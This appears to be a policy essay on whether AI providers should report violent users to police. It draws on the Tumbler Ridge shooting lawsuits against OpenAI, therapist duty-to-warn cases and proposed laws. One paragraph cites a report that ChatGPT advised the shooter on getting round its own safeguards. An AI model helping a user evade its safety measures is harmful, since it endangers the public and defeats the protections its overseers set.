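The lawsuits allege much more than the agreed facts. The parents of a girl who was critically wounded sued in March, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. Plaintiffs who sued in April claim that the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI and Altman of aiding and abetting the shooting. In September, OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported the further allegation that executives had been protecting the company's reputation.

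If the account was flagged for planning, OpenAI's judgement that there was no credible plan will be hard to defend. But a classifier might give a crime novel the same label, so the case should depend on what the reviewers read in the conversation and how they assessed it.

The plaintiffs sued in California partly because they could win more money there. Their lawyers told CP24 (2026) that Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and that the estates of the murdered children can't claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia. In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province had been preparing its own case since the summer (CP24, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge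 tragedy, attorney general says*, 2026) and has now sued too.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada because the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could explain what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, where a Californian court can't compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). That is a fair point about evidence, though moving the cases would also greatly reduce what OpenAI might have to pay. Later in September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

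In November, OpenAI added a free-speech argument, claiming that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This seems a better answer to the charge that ChatGPT's replies helped the shooter than to the charge that OpenAI's staff should have called the police. The replies may matter too, because Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting round its safeguards.

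OpenAI also asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, but a California judge has ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the released conversations include those from June 2025, other people will be able to judge how clear the warning was.

Florida is also testing how far a provider is responsible for what violent users do. In June it sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they failed to warn the public that ChatGPT could be dangerous. The state's attorney general is separately conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

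### How many false alarms are worth one warning

According to MobileSyrup, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company uses automated systems but leaves "the toughest calls to human judgment". Kwon said it has to balance safety against the privacy of more than a billion users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. With so many users, even a small change in the threshold for calling the police affects many people.

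Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of the account owners would go on to attack somebody. A strict reporting rule, which requires a target, a method and a date, might produce 200 reports and include 5 of the 20. A looser rule might produce 4,000 reports and include 15. In this made-up example, the looser rule identifies 10 more attackers but produces 3,800 more reports, or 380 for each additional attacker.

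Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the other 379 people. Having a trained officer talk to them may be acceptable for a chance to prevent a massacre, but sending armed police to the door of somebody in a mental-health crisis can end in a death. A provider that reports people more readily therefore has to consider who receives the report. A malicious user could also exploit weak checks by typing threats into somebody else's account.

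A report may also be more useful to the police than the provider expects. In Tumbler Ridge, police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this history, and the police hadn't seen the conversations that the reviewers had, so neither could judge the risk as well as someone with both. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face could explain the July attack alone. A report might still not have prevented the shooting, because police might have visited again and found no grounds to act.

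Anthropic had an easier decision in the cases described in its September threat report than OpenAI did, because OpenAI had to predict what one person would do. When Anthropic told the authorities about the platform that was supplying life-science researchers with banned access to Claude, it was reporting an organised business for its past actions.

### Therapists and the duty to warn

The usual model for a legal duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or by the standards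 of their profession should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to that person.

The courts soon limited the duty. In a case decided in 1980, a boy in custody had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. The county released him, and he killed a child within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn, because there was no identifiable victim. Canadian law is a little broader. In 1999, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality where there was a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The pupils of a particular school would be such a group, but a user who wrote only about wanting to shoot people might not have threatened any identifiable group.

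The comparison between a provider and a therapist is weakened by differences in what they know and how many people they deal with. A therapist is trained, knows the patient and can ask another question, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript that might be a confession, a short story or a role-play. A therapist also has only a few dozen patients, so can realistically be required to think carefully about each one.

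The comparison is much stronger once someone at the company has read the conversations and considered calling the police. By then, the provider knows about a particular danger, and it may be the only organisation that does. It seems reasonable to expect it to handle that decision with professional care, including advice from threat assessment specialists.

The main objection to reporting is that people will stop confiding. Somebody frightened by their own violent thoughts may turn to a chatbot because it feels private, and a calm answer might help. If they expect a visit from the police, they may say nothing or use an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody would notice. There is some evidence for this from therapy. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides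 by about 5%, perhaps because patients held back or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One such study isn't conclusive, since states differ in many other ways, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

OpenAI has treated suicide differently for a similar reason. In 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A crisis line can help a person who is willing to talk, and there is no third party to protect.

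### What a law could require

American privacy law already lets a communications company disclose messages to the authorities when it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens somebody's life, and Canadian law has a similar exception. But a company that reports someone before there is an emergency has less protection, so legislators who want earlier warnings would probably have to widen these exceptions.

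The new laws on frontier AI don't fill this gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers report their own safety incidents, not dangerous users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, comes closer by requiring companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but it doesn't make them warn anybody else. In Canada, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, said in April that "all options are on the table", as Barrie 360 reported, which leaves open whether the government wants a duty to report.

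Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told OPB that the shooting shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He has a point, because OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting threats, applied it in private and changed it after people had died. A public rule would at least let legislators debate the threshold beforehand.

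The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host other people's content to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. It isn't settled how far this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot. The United States similarly requires providers to report sexual images of children once they know of them. The American clearing house for those reports received more than 36 million in 2023, far more than the police could investigate. Threats would be even harder to sort, because software can recognise a known image but cannot tell from a sentence what the writer intends to do.

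A duty that begins only when a company knows of a threat gives the company a reason not to look for threats, as does liability based on knowledge. A better law would require large providers to review serious threats in the first place, and protect them from lawsuits over reports they make in good faith. It would also require them to publish how many people they report and how many of those reports prove useful. The reports should go to a specialist unit that can check a person's history before anyone visits them.
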